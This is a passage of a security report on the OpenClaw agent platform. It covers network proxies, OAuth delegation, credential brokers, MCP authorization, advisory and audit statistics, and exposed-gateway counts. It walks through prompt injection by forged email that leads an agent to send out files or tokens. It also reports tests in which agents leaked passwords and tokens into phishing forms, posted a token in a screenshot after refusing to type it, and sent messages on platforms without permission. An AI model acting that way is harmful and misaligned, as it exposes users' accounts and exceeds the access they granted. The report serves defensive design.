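Network addresses have the same gap. An agent routinely fetches web addresses that someone else supplied, and one of them may point to a private service that the gateway can reach but the attacker cannot. On a rented cloud server, for example, a special internal address may provide credentials to any program on the machine. OpenClaw originally checked each address before fetching it, but the check and the fetch looked up the host name separately. The name's owner could therefore return a harmless address for the check and an internal one for the fetch.

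OpenClaw can now send its traffic through a proxy that looks up the hostname, applies its rules to the resulting address and makes the connection itself. According to OpenClaw's *Network proxy*, the operator must provide the proxy and write its rules. OpenClaw only routes traffic to it, using a component called Proxyline. A test command checks whether the proxy allows a public website and blocks a temporary server on the local computer, but OpenClaw cannot verify the other rules.

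The routing covers ordinary web and WebSocket connections made by OpenClaw's own process. Programs that the agent starts from the shell and some plugins may bypass the proxy and connect directly, and the IRC adapter always does. To cover these connections, the operator needs a firewall or a sandbox whose only way out is the proxy. Hermes Agent, a comparable platform, by default refuses to start a Docker sandbox if the operator has enabled its proxy but the proxy is not running, according to Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)*.

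OpenClaw's suggested starting rules block internal and reserved addresses. They would protect a private service on Ruth's home network, but they would not stop the agent from sending her accounts folder to the forger's server, which has an ordinary public address. To prevent that, she would need a list of permitted destinations, which is hard to write for an agent that browses the web. Even a short list would have to include her mail provider, so the agent could still send the folder in reply to the forger's email.

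## Credentials for acting on a user's behalf

Ruth's network filter, however strict, has to let the agent reach her mail provider and the site that hosts her code. The credential attached to each request determines what those services allow the agent to access. These credentials are separate from the gateway's own token, which controls who can reach the agent.

Ruth's email and code hosting are connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to the storage list in OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs*, her gateway might hold the following:

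| Credential | Location | Account that the service records |
|---|---|---|
| Key or login for the model provider | A database for each agent | Ruth's |
| Telegram bot token | The configuration, an environment variable or a separate file | The bot's |
| Slack tokens | The configuration or environment variables | The bot's |
| WhatsApp login | A file in the credentials folder | The one linked to the gateway |
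| Tokens for email and code hosting | A database shared by the whole gateway | Ruth's |
| Cookies for websites | The profile of the agent's browser | Ruth's, if she logged in as herself |

A thief with the model key can run up a large bill. Even a token that only permits reading mail could let a thief into accounts whose passwords the agent never had, because other services send password-reset links to the mailbox.

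### Impersonation and delegation

OAuth is a standard that lets a user give a program access to part of an account without sharing the password. An authorization server asks the user for consent, then issues the program an access token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines two ways for one party to act for another with such a token. In impersonation, the service receiving the token cannot distinguish the program from the user. In delegation, the token names both the user and the program acting for them.

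Suppose the agent deletes one of Ruth's code repositories. Under impersonation, the code host's log records that Ruth deleted it. Under delegation, the log can record that her agent deleted it on her behalf, and the host can block agents from deleting repositories. Ruth's Slack bot posts under its own name, and Slack has no record of whether Ruth or Dana prompted the post, so this is neither impersonation nor delegation.

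Naming the agent in a token does not by itself limit what the agent can do. A delegation token could carry every permission Ruth has, and Jones and colleagues note that an impersonation token can be restricted in scope or time, or to a single use. An operator therefore has to check both whom a token names and what it permits.

NIST's *Back to the Future* reports that people now commonly give agents their own personal or work credentials, and warns that nobody can then establish who carried out a transaction. It also criticises running an agent under the user's local account, because the agent then impersonates the user and has broad access. Ruth's installation runs the agent this way by default.

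### One delegated request, step by step

Ruth asks the agent to find the web host's new backup address in her email and propose a change to her backup script. The agent will submit the change as a pull request, which she can review before merging. Suppose her code host supports token exchange, in which a program trades one token for another with different contents.

1. **Consent.** The code host's authorization page opens in Ruth's browser. She logs in and agrees that the agent may open pull requests, and the gateway receives a token representing her. This is ordinary OAuth; the token-exchange specification covers only the steps in which programs trade tokens.

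2. **Request.** The gateway sends the authorization server Ruth's token as the subject token and the agent's own token as the actor token. It also names the target service and the scope it wants. Without an actor token it could obtain only an impersonation token.

3. **Decision.** The server validates both tokens. It should also authenticate the gateway, since otherwise anyone who stole Ruth's token could trade it for others. Her token may contain a field called `may_act`, which lists who may act for her. The server can refuse the request, and it can also decide not to name the agent in the new token.

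4. **Use.** If the exchange succeeds, the gateway sends the new token to the code host with the pull request.

The token could contain these fields:

| Field | Value for this task | What the code host can check or log |
|---|---|---|
| Subject (`sub`) | Ruth | Whether Ruth herself has access to the repository |
| Actor (`act`) | Ruth's agent | Whether a rule about agents applies, and whom to name in the log |
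| Audience (`aud`) | The code host | Whether the token was meant for another service |
| Scope (`scope`) | Open pull requests | Whether the token covers the operation |
| Expiry (`exp`) | Ten minutes after issue | Whether the token is still valid |

The gateway should request a separate token for each service. If one request lists several scopes and several services, it asks for every scope at every service:

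permissions requested = scopes × services.

Suppose the agent needs to read mail and write code. A single request for "read" and "write" access to both services would also cover reading code and writing to the mailbox. A forged email could then cause the agent to send messages.

A token can also record a chain of actors. If the code host passes the task to a testing service, that service's token can name the host as the current actor and the agent as an earlier one. But Jones and colleagues require the recipient to ignore earlier actors when deciding on access, so the testing service can log that an agent started the task but cannot refuse the task for that reason.

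Revoking Ruth's original token does not necessarily revoke a token obtained from it, because the exchange creates no lasting link between them. The specification leaves it to each implementation whether revoking the first token also revokes the second. A short expiry limits how long the second token keeps working after the first is revoked. The tokens in the specification's examples last a minute and an hour.

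The code host's log is useful evidence because the agent cannot edit it. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga argues that investigators should treat an agent's account of its own actions only as a claim. He criticises recent US government guidance on agent incidents for omitting identity systems and access tokens from its list of places to monitor, which includes the model, its surrounding software, the host and the network. Even a perfect log at the code host would show only that Ruth's agent opened the pull request, not whether she or a forged email had prompted the change.

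### The same forged email with two tokens

If the email the agent finds is a forgery containing several instructions for it, and the model follows them all, the damage at the code host depends on the token the agent holds. The table compares a token that has full access to Ruth's account with the ten-minute token that can only open pull requests.

| Instruction in the email | Full account token | Pull-request token |
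|---|---|---|
| Make a private repository public | Succeeds | The host refuses |
| Give the forger access to the repository | Succeeds | The host refuses |
| Change the script to send backups to the forger | Takes effect at once | Waits for Ruth to merge it |
| Put private text in a pull request on a public repository | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Send the token to the forger | The forger can use the account until Ruth revokes the token | The forger can open pull requests for up to ten minutes |

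The narrow token blocks the first two instructions however persuasive the email is, because the host checks the operation against the token's scope and never interprets the email. Whether the third instruction succeeds depends on Ruth. She asked for the backup address to be changed, so she could easily approve the forger's address unless she checks it with the web host.

The fourth instruction succeeds with either token because a pull request contains text, and on a public repository anyone can read it. The pull request's author might also be able to run code, because many projects test proposed changes automatically. If those tests have access to secrets, a malicious change could collect them. On an actual host, the agent may also need permission to upload its change to a separate branch, which is broader than the access the example assumes.

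Neither token limits what the agent does elsewhere, such as in Ruth's mailbox.

### Where the credentials are stored

OpenClaw advises operators to assume that anything in its data folder may contain secrets, and to set file permissions so that only their own account can read the folder. This keeps out other users of the computer, but a skill's script normally runs under the operator's account and can read whatever the operator can.

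Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* reports that the malicious skills in the ClawHavoc campaign mainly targeted a plain-text file of credentials in OpenClaw's folder. A thief can copy such a file without manipulating the model or defeating the gateway's authentication. NVIDIA's NemoClaw also keeps credentials as plain text and relies on file permissions to protect them, according to NVIDIA's *Where does an AI coding agent store its API keys* (2026).

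OpenClaw also supports secret references, which replace a credential in the configuration with a pointer to where it is stored. The gateway fetches the credentials when it starts and keeps them in memory. In May 2026, OpenClaw described this as optional for each credential and warned that the agent could still read any plain-text copies left in its files. The operator gets the full benefit only after moving every supported credential to a reference and confirming with the audit command that no plain-text copies remain.

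OpenClaw's list of credentials that can be replaced with references, published in June, excludes those that the program creates or renews itself, such as OAuth logins and the WhatsApp login file. If a reference points to another file in OpenClaw's own folder, malware that copies the whole folder still gets the secret. References also don't protect against a malicious plugin, because its code runs as part of the gateway and may be able to read the gateway's memory.

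OpenClaw now stores model logins and MCP tokens in SQLite databases, as it has done with conversation records since version 2.0. Its storage documentation mentions no encryption of these databases and recommends encrypting the whole disk. Disk encryption protects Ruth's data if someone steals her computer while it is switched off, but not from malware running under her account, because the operating system decrypts the database files for any program allowed to read them.

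The shared database also reduces the protection that short-lived tokens provide. Besides access tokens, it holds the refresh tokens used to obtain new ones and the secrets that some services use to recognise the gateway. Someone who copied the file could therefore get new access tokens after the old ones expired. NIST recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which requires the caller to prove that it has a particular private key. A stolen token is useless without that key, but malware could still use the token if it found the key on the same computer.

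Conversation records can also contain secrets, such as a password that Ruth pasted into a chat, despite OpenClaw's automatic redaction. Sandbox folders can accumulate copies of files that the agent has read, including any secrets in them. Help Net Security reports that version 2.0's guided setup looks for AI logins already on the computer, including those for Codex and ChatGPT. A new user then doesn't have to create a key, but the agent may share an account that she also uses for other work.

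OpenClaw now blocks one way of swapping credentials by ignoring model-provider credentials in a project folder's settings file. Otherwise, an attacker could put their own model key in that file, and the agent of a user who downloaded the folder would use the attacker's account.

### Agents that reveal their own credentials

An agent can also leak secrets without any malware. *Phishing the agent* (2026), from the identity company Okta, describes tests of OpenClaw agents with several models. One agent, whose model lacked the usual safety training, had to fill in a form on a mock website that asked for an email address. It entered the address along with a password, an API key and a GitHub access token.

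SC Media's *Phishing the agent* describes other cases from the same tests. In one, the researchers simulated a takeover of the Telegram account that controlled an agent. The agent refused to type a token into the chat, but they persuaded it to post a screenshot that showed the token. Another agent handed over a refresh token and only then warned that the token should be revoked. Agents also tried to transfer session cookies when they could not finish a task as intended.

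These individual cases don't show how often such leaks happen. Okta and its subsidiary Auth0 also sell the identity controls they recommend as a remedy. But the argument for keeping secrets away from the model doesn't depend on the frequency of leaks, because a form or screenshot can't reveal a token that the model's context and tools never contain.

### What a credential broker prevents

A credential broker is a separate program that holds the secrets and adds them to outgoing requests. The agent sends the code host a request with a placeholder where the token would go. The broker replaces the placeholder with the token after the request has left the agent's environment, so the token never appears in the model's context or the agent's files. Hermes Agent offers an outgoing proxy that works this way.

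The broker has to be isolated from the agent. If both run under the same account and the agent has an unrestricted shell, the agent may be able to read the broker's files. Project Navi, a company that responded to NIST's request for comments on agent identity, proposes separate containers for the untrusted coding agent, the broker and privileged operations. This is a proposed design, not evidence from a working deployment.

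Some tools add the secret to a command instead of a network request. The database company Turso describes an encrypted vault that does this and logs which secrets each command received, which folder it ran in and whether it succeeded. The log would help Ruth investigate a leak. But a program that receives a secret can print it, so this method offers less protection if the agent can choose any command.

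A broker also has to check where each request is going. If it replaced the placeholder with the token in every request, a forged email could make the agent send a request to the forger's server, and the broker would deliver the token there. OpenClaw's control page had the same flaw, since it sent the gateway token to any address in a link.

A correctly built broker stops an attacker from stealing the credential, but he can still misuse the access it gives. If the forged email tells the agent to send out the accounts folder, the agent makes an ordinary request to the mail service and the broker adds the mail credential, as it does for every permitted request. The forger can't use the credential from another computer. He can act only through the agent, and only while it is running under his influence, so Ruth can stop him by shutting down the gateway, which would not work if he had copied a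 long-lived token.

This advantage can disappear if the credential is too broad. With full access to Ruth's code-hosting account, a manipulated agent could give the forger's account access to her repositories, or create a new key and send it to him. He would then have lasting access without obtaining the broker's token. A token limited to pull requests would prevent this, so a broker works best with narrow permissions.

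### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

MCP connects an agent to outside services through programs called MCP servers. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the protocol's current revision of 28 July 2026, makes authorization optional. A server reached over HTTP should follow the OAuth-based rules if it supports authorization. A server that runs as a local program, communicating through standard input and output, should instead take its credentials from the environment. If Ruth runs such a local server on her home computer, it has whatever key she gave it, with none of the protections below.

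Over HTTP, the gateway first contacts the server without a token. The server rejects the request and returns a link to information about its authorization server. The gateway then opens the authorization server's page in Ruth's browser. After she approves access, the gateway receives a token.

When the gateway requests a token, it must name the MCP server the token is for. That server must neither accept nor pass on tokens issued for any other server. Suppose Ruth connects a calendar service and her code host, and the gateway mistakenly sends her code-host token to the calendar server. A server that follows the rules would refuse the token, but a malicious one could try it at the code host. The gateway must therefore never send a server a token issued for another.

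The July revision also addresses attacks in which one authorization server poses as another. The gateway must record which server it is dealing with and, if the reply names a server, check that the two match. Naming the server is still only recommended, but it is expected to become compulsory. According to the change notes of the Model Context Protocol (2026), the gateway must also store separate client credentials for each authorization server and never reuse them with another. The Agentic AI Foundation describes these changes as making the relationships between servers explicit.

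The rules on scope are less strict. A gateway should request only what it needs, and a server can ask for more when an operation requires it. When this happens, the gateway requests

new scopes = scopes requested before ∪ scopes needed now,

where ∪ combines the two lists. This avoids losing a permission that the next operation might need, but Ruth's token for a service can grow over time, and this procedure has no step that removes a scope when a task ends. If each increase requires her approval, she may also stop reading the requests. NIST warns of the same fatigue, comparing it to attacks that send people login prompts until they approve one.

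The protocol doesn't require a token to name the agent as an actor, and the authorization rules don't list token exchange among their standards. A service can learn which client program obtained the token, but an implementation can follow these rules without providing delegation as Jones and colleagues define it.

### Standards for agent identity

Token exchange already provides a field for the actor, and most newer work concerns how different organisations should use it consistently. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has received several proposals. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) would standardise how different kinds of token name the actor and record whether it is a person or a program. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan et al., 2026) defines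 six methods for preserving a chain of actors across several exchanges. Some of these methods disclose only part of the chain. Both documents are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit and which expire after about six months unless renewed.

NIST began with a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which proposed a project to show how existing standards could apply to agents inside companies. One of the project's topics is tracking where an agent's prompts and data came from, to help decide what the agent may do. OpenClaw's tool calls carry no record of these sources, and a token that names Ruth and her agent would not add one.

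The project published its ten principles in October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026), which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. An agent's permissions should be decided separately from what it tries to do, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and products do not fully meet every principle.

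The OpenID Foundation maintains a widely used login standard built on OAuth. Its white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) argues for replacing impersonation with delegated authority. In a March 2026 response to NIST, a group at the foundation pointed to a gap between the detailed decisions people expect from identity systems and what organisations have deployed (OpenID Foundation, 2026).

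| Work | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (IETF) | Proposed Standard |
| McGuinness's actor profile (IETF) | First draft, April 2026; listed expiry 1 November 2026 |
| Prasad and colleagues' actor chains (IETF) | Second draft, June 2026; expires 17 December 2026 |
| NIST concept paper | Draft; comments closed 2 April 2026 |
| NIST design principles | Blog post, 27 October 2026; a practice guide is planned |
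| OpenID Foundation white paper | Published October 2025; not a standard |
| MCP authorization | Current specification, July 2026; optional |

Most of this work will reach companies before individuals like Ruth. A company can register its agents centrally and require its own services to recognise them. Ruth depends on what her mail provider and code host offer, and they may be unable to tell her agent from her if she gives it her password. NIST's concept paper deferred agents for individuals to possible later stages, although the October principles also cover consumers. NIST reports that the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, is in the early stages of exploring ways to give agents credentials bound to a user's identity. The agency expects people to keep sharing their own credentials with agents until the secure method is also easy.

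## What advisories, audits and internet scans show

A single advisory covers only one failed check, so several groups have counted advisories, user complaints, audit findings and gateways reachable from the public internet to try to learn which parts of a platform fail most often. Their results depend heavily on what they counted and where they looked.

### Where the advisories fall

Suwansathit and colleagues sorted 470 OpenClaw advisories, dated from 31 January to 15 April 2026, by the component where the unsafe operation happened. They compared the result with a February snapshot of 190 advisories.

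| Component | February snapshot | Full set, April |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 40 (21.1%) | 121 (25.7%) |
| Channel adapters | 35 (18.4%) | 119 (25.3%) |
| Command policy | 46 (24.2%) | 77 (16.4%) |
| Tool dispatch | 40 (21.1%) | 69 (14.7%) |
| Container boundary | 17 (8.9%) | 39 (8.3%) |
| Plugin and skill distribution | 7 (3.7%) | 28 (6.0%) |
| The model's context | 5 (2.6%) | 11 (2.3%) |
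| Three other components | 0 | 6 (1.3%) |

The gateway and the channel adapters together account for just over half of the April total. The gateway also has the most serious flaws, with 7 critical and 47 high-severity advisories. These make up 45% of its advisories, compared with 41% for the container boundary.

Command policy had the most advisories in February but only the third most in April, although its count rose from 46 to 77. The gateway's count may have grown because researchers turned their attention to it, rather than because its code got worse. The advisories also came in bursts, with 73 from a coordinated audit, 150 in the last twelve days of February and 247 after that. AISLE alone found 15 of the first 73, so a single searcher could shift the totals.

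Advisories also differ in how large a flaw they describe, and several can stem from one design mistake, so the number of separate mistakes is probably well below 470. In February, researchers found three ways past the command allowlist, each counted as its own advisory. OpenClaw misread commands that continued on a new line, did not recognise programs that can act as many other programs, and banned certain options by their full names although the programs also accepted shortened ones. Suwansathit and colleagues trace all three to the assumption that a command's text shows what it will do. By contrast, a single advisory about Docker settings required 691 new lines of code, because OpenClaw had been passing those settings to Docker without checking them.

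The small number for the model's context is also misleading, because under OpenClaw's rule on prompt injection most successful attacks would never become advisories.

### How moderate flaws combine

The study's main finding is that each part of OpenClaw handled trust separately, so flaws that looked moderate on their own could combine into a serious attack. Its main example starts with the tools that let the agent act as a gateway client.

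1. A caller could specify which gateway address to use, and OpenClaw passed that address on without checking it. The client sends its token when it connects. A tool call that named an attacker's server would therefore deliver the token to the attacker.
2. With the token, the attacker could connect to the real gateway as an operator. The gateway let operators relay commands to nodes, and one of these commands changed a node's approval settings. The attacker could add a program to the permitted list and then run it.

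Each piece of code relied on an assumption that seemed reasonable on its own. The messaging code depended on its callers being trustworthy, and the tool code depended on addresses being safe by convention. The relay code treated permission to run commands as permission to change the rules about commands. No part of the platform had information about the whole path from the model's output to the program that ran.

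Suwansathit and colleagues describe the chain as three advisories, each of moderate or high severity, but cite only two. One of these covers the address flaw, which developers had to fix in two places. Suwansathit and colleagues also call the attack unauthenticated. The attacker needs no password at the start, but must influence a tool call, perhaps through a forged email, and then reach the gateway. The loopback default makes the gateway harder to reach.

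The paper argues that combined attacks resist repairs to a single layer. That claim is too strong for this example, since a repair at either step would have broken the chain. But fixing one chain does little to reveal the next. Cyera's four sandbox and ownership flaws, published in May after the study's data ended, combined in a similar way and support the general finding better than one example could.

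Flaws can also combine across agents. One OpenClaw agent can send a message into another agent's session. OpenClaw used to store that message as a user message, because model providers expect a conversation to alternate between user and assistant. An agent that obeyed a forged email could therefore pass the forger's instructions to a second agent with different tools. OpenClaw now records whether text stored as a user message came from an outside user, another session or the platform itself, and adds a notice that the model can read.

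Suwansathit and colleagues propose extending these labels to everything in the model's context. A single check would then compare the origin of a request with the command and its arguments before anything ran. They did not build or test this design.

### Complaints from users and developers

Advisories leave out people who had trouble with OpenClaw but never reported a vulnerability. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) looked for them on Reddit and in OpenClaw's public GitHub issues. They used two language models to search more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026, read the 1,218 candidates this produced, and kept 162. They also kept 180 of 358 GitHub issues with a security label.

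Two people then matched each report to types in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software errors, and a third settled disagreements. One report could receive several labels, and there were 521 labels in total.

| Category | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Access (authentication and permissions) | 184 | 35.3% |
| Exposure of sensitive data | 96 | 18.4% |
| Injection | 87 | 16.7% |
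| Unsafe execution, including skills and plugins | 61 | 11.7% |
| Handling of secrets | 35 | 6.7% |
| Network | 22 | 4.2% |
| Uncontrolled use of resources | 18 | 3.5% |
| Monitoring | 18 | 3.5% |

Access also ranks first here, which fits the large share of advisories at the gateway and the channel adapters. However, Akhond and colleagues sorted reports by type of error, while Suwansathit and colleagues sorted them by location, so a gateway advisory can concern either a leaked token or a crash.

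This method finds some problems that rarely appear in advisories. One user's agent got stuck retrying a task overnight and used about two million tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) in six hours. Another user connected an agent to Discord and Telegram and complained that it then sent messages on Discord and Instagram without permission.

Akhond and colleagues treat the labels as reports of concern, not as confirmed vulnerabilities. Some of the posts they quote do not describe the writer's own experience. One discusses what a malicious email could do, and another repeats a claim that more than 900 gateways were exposed, so part of this evidence comes from the internet scans discussed below. Reddit posts received about two labels each and GitHub issues about one, so Reddit supplied 63% of the labels from fewer than half of the reports.

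The models may have missed relevant posts. The researchers read 200 posts that both models had rejected and found nothing relevant, but a sample of that size is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 1.5%. If the models rejected 20,000 posts, that would be

20,000 × 0.015 = 300

missed posts, more than the 162 they kept. Akhond and colleagues accordingly describe their counts as lower bounds.

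### Reports that the maintainers rejected

The published advisories are themselves a selection. In a post on OpenClaw's website, Steinberger gives the figures for private reports received from 10 January to 30 April 2026:

| | All reports | Labelled critical |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 1,309 | 109 |
| Published | 535 | 14 |
| Closed as invalid | 746 | 95 |

Steinberger argues that the more alarming a report is, the more likely it is to be wrong. His figures support this. The maintainers closed 87% of the critical reports, compared with

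(746 − 95) ÷ (1,309 − 109) ≈ 54%

of the others. He attributes the volume to attention and incentives, since OpenClaw is the most closely watched project of its kind and researchers gain standing from each CVE number. Some reports, he says, complained only that an agent runs commands or that a person with the token can misuse it. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their payments for bug reports in January after receiving many that looked technical but described nothing exploitable.

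The maintainers' decisions also depend on OpenClaw's trust model. Under that model, a report can accurately describe what the software does and still be invalid, as with an injection that uses only permitted tools. Steinberger's totals do not separate these reports from mistaken ones, so Ruth cannot tell from the figure of 746 how many of the rejected reports described something she would want to prevent.

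Public databases create the opposite problem by listing some flaws more than once. Corgea, which tracks vulnerable software packages, lists some OpenClaw entries marked "Duplicate Advisory". Counting these entries inflates the total. Suwansathit and colleagues do not mention removing duplicates from their count of 470.

### The Trail of Bits audit

An audit avoids some of these problems because the reviewers are assigned to a project and check their own findings. OpenClaw had one in 2026 through a programme that the security company Trail of Bits runs with OpenAI, one of the OpenClaw Foundation's major donors. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how AI models search the code for possible flaws and engineers separate the real ones from plausible mistakes. Each project gets a week of one engineer's time.

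ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of OpenClaw's own account, lists 24 confirmed flaws from 27 private advisories. Two were of high severity, 16 medium and 6 low, and none was critical. OpenClaw fixed those that needed action in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33. Four kinds of error recurred:

- **Permissions did not carry over correctly from one step to the next.** If Dana may only read files and her request starts a sub-agent, the sub-agent should have the same limit.
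- **The code had several internal names for one thing.** A rule that blocks a session under one name may then miss it under another.
- **A check no longer matched what the program went on to do.** The sandbox file flaws that Cyera found were of this kind.
- **Running tasks ignored revoked access.** The audit's lesson was to check permissions again during long tasks, so that revocation takes effect at once.

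These errors arise between steps or between components, so the audit, which had different reviewers and covered later code, supports Suwansathit and colleagues' main finding. The revocation error also occurs outside the gateway. stack.watch lists a ClawHub flaw from 26 September that let the person who first published an organisation's skill still transfer or delete it after losing their privileges in the organisation. ClawHub checked its record of the original publisher before it checked the person's current role.

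Only 8% of the audit's findings were high severity, while 45% of the gateway advisories up to April were high or critical. OpenClaw had fixed hundreds of flaws in between, so some improvement is likely. But the two percentages cover different parts of the code, and different people may have assigned the scores. A short review also cannot establish that no critical flaws remained.

### Tests of OpenClaw's variants

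Several Chinese companies sell or host their own versions of OpenClaw. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six products on 205 harmful tasks in 13 categories, including stealing passwords, spreading to other computers and deleting files. The study recorded more than 1,200 exchanges, about one attempt per task for each product.

| Product | Developer and type | Attacks that succeeded |
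|---|---|---|
| MaxClaw | MiniMax; hosted in the cloud | 16% |
| OpenClaw | Open source; runs locally | 19% |
| ArkClaw | Volcano Engine; hosted in the cloud | 30% |
| KimiClaw | Moonshot AI; hosted, or linked to a local gateway | 41% |
| AutoClaw | Zhipu AI; desktop program | 50% |
| QClaw | Tencent; desktop program controlled from WeChat | 55% |

The products used different models, so these results are not a ranking of the platforms' security. OpenClaw's figure comes from a run with GPT-5.4 mini, while QClaw used Claude Sonnet 4 and AutoClaw used GLM-4.6V.

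A fairer comparison is between OpenClaw and KimiClaw when both used Kimi K2.5. The surrounding software still mattered. Attempts to spread to other computers succeeded 8% of the time on OpenClaw (1 of 12 tasks) and 67% on KimiClaw (8 of 12). Wang and colleagues suggest that KimiClaw carries out longer sequences of tool calls with fewer restrictions. But attempts to send data out succeeded more often on OpenClaw (20% against 0%), as did attempts to obtain credentials (29% against 14%).

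The tests began after a harmful instruction had reached the agent, so unlike the advisories, they show whether the product refused or blocked the instruction, not whether a stranger could have sent it. Some of the tasks are also ordinary administration. Success rates were highest for exploring the computer and its network, where a typical task was to list files or open connections. Ruth might well ask for that herself, and an agent that refused would be less useful to her.

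### Counting exposed gateways

Published counts of OpenClaw gateways that anyone on the internet can reach range from about 21,000 to 500,000. *OpenClaw in the Wild* describes how Censys, a company that continually scans the internet, searched for the title of the control page. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* describes daily scans by the security company Bitsight.

Three different figures from February come from SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' security. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) reports the number of network addresses, and Rankiteo's summary of an Infosecurity Magazine article reports the number of gateways at those addresses. *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* reports a much higher total.

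The largest figure came from a Censys search. According to Claw Times, Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks ran it during an interview with VentureBeat, a week after the same kind of search had given him 230,000. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) describes another Censys search from about the same time.

| Count | Date in 2026 | Search | What it counted |
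|---|---|---|---|
| 21,639 | 31 January | Censys | Control pages with either of the project's two earlier names in the title |
| More than 30,000 | 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight | Every distinct gateway seen on port 18789 on any day |
| 28,663 | 9 February | SecurityScorecard | Network addresses with a control page |
| 40,214 | February | SecurityScorecard | Gateways at those addresses |
| More than 135,000 | February | SecurityScorecard | The running total when the article was written |
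| About 500,000 | Late March | Maor, using Censys | Results of a search during an interview |
| 63,070 | 31 March | CyberDesserts, using Censys | Live gateways that Censys identified as OpenClaw on four ports |

Some of these figures do not conflict. The counts of 28,663 and 40,214 differ because one address can have several gateways. Bitsight's total includes gateways that were online for only one day. The figure of 135,000 is a snapshot of a changing total, since SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* describes a public dashboard that updates every 15 minutes.

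The two late-March figures are harder to reconcile because both came from Censys, yet one is about eight times the other. CyberDesserts published its query, so readers can check what it counted, while Maor only read out his totals. His figure has nevertheless spread further, and *ASTELD*, a paper that classifies AI agents, repeats it as evidence that people use OpenClaw in ways it wasn't designed for.

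CyberDesserts's conclusion that exposure fell by 53% in six weeks is unsound, because it compares its own figure with SecurityScorecard's 135,000, which came from a search that used a different method. CyberDesserts's figure is also nearly three times Censys's January count, but that comparison has the same flaw, and the January query may also have missed gateways that had already adopted the name OpenClaw. Bitsight's daily scans used one method throughout and show rapid growth, including a 177% increase between 27 and 28 January.

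Censys found that most of the exposed gateway control pages it could reach still required a token. Xakep's *ИИ-агент или угроза?* (2026), a chronology in a Russian security magazine, reports that the eight unprotected gateways Jamieson O'Reilly found were among a few dozen he checked by hand. That is a worrying share, but the sample was small and came from the project's first weeks.

A token may also offer little protection. Cruz found that OpenClaw accepted the single letter "a" as a token. He writes that people ended up exposed by renting a cloud server, setting the gateway to listen on all addresses so they could reach it from anywhere, and then turning off whichever safeguard produced the next error message.

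SecurityScorecard flagged 12,812 gateways as vulnerable to remote code execution. Such counts can overstate the risk, because an attacker may be able to exploit a known flaw in an old version only under certain conditions, such as already having the shared secret. AISLE repeats the claim that 93% of some 42,000 exposed gateways were vulnerable through their default configuration. This is hard to reconcile with the loopback default, which keeps a gateway out of internet scans.

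Scans also miss a large part of the risk. Ruth's gateway would not appear in any of these counts, but CVE-2026-25253 and ClawJacked both worked against gateways like hers through the operator's browser. A forged email can also reach her agent, whatever address the gateway listens on. As CyberDesserts points out, a falling count could mean that operators have closed a port but left the agent's permissions as broad as before.

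### Comparing OpenClaw with other platforms

These measurements don't show whether OpenClaw is less secure than its competitors. To compare failure rates, researchers would need to know how many installations each platform has and how thoroughly people have searched its code for vulnerabilities. GitHub stars measure attention, not installations, and there is no comparable study of the advisories for GoClaw, ZeptoClaw or NanoClaw.

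The nearest thing to a common yardstick is the programme behind the OpenClaw audit, because it applies a similar method to many projects. Trail of Bits reports 2,055 issues across 72 codebases, an average of

2,055 ÷ 72 ≈ 29

for each. OpenClaw's 24 confirmed flaws are close to that average. But the programme's total may include issues that are not vulnerabilities, and the projects differ in size and purpose. The comparison gives some reason to doubt that OpenClaw's code is unusually careless. It does not show that its design is safe, since a cryptography library with the same number of flaws would not also be reading strangers' email with access to a shell.

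## A defensible design, requirement by requirement

The flaws described so far break a fairly small set of rules, which the table states as eight requirements for a platform that acts on a user's behalf. Each has a test that would expose a failure. The last column shows how well OpenClaw met each requirement in late 2026 with the default settings for a single operator.

| Requirement | Test | OpenClaw's position |
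|---|---|---|
| Every request carries a verified origin | Let an email prompt a tool call, then look for the email in the record of that call | Partly met: the platform verifies devices and senders, but a tool call carries no record of the text behind it |
| Permissions come from the server's record | Connect a read-only device and have it request administrator access | Mostly met, but trusted local connections can still gain wider access silently |
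| Authority is limited to the task | While the agent runs a backup, have it open an unrelated private folder | Not met |
| Untrusted text cannot widen that authority | Repeat a task with a hostile email in the mailbox and compare what the platform permits | Met only in the sense that the agent already has nearly all the operator's authority |
| The policy lies outside the agent's reach | Have the agent edit its approval settings from the shell | Not met, although the gateway's own settings tool now has strict limits |
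| The platform repeats its checks at the moment of use | Approve a script, change the file, then let the command run | Partly met, once the operator has turned approvals on |
| Revocation stops running work | Remove a device while a long command that it requested is running | Met for people removed from a shared session, but not for devices |
| The agent cannot edit the log of its actions | Have the agent delete every trace of its last command, then look for a surviving copy | Not met on the gateway's computer |

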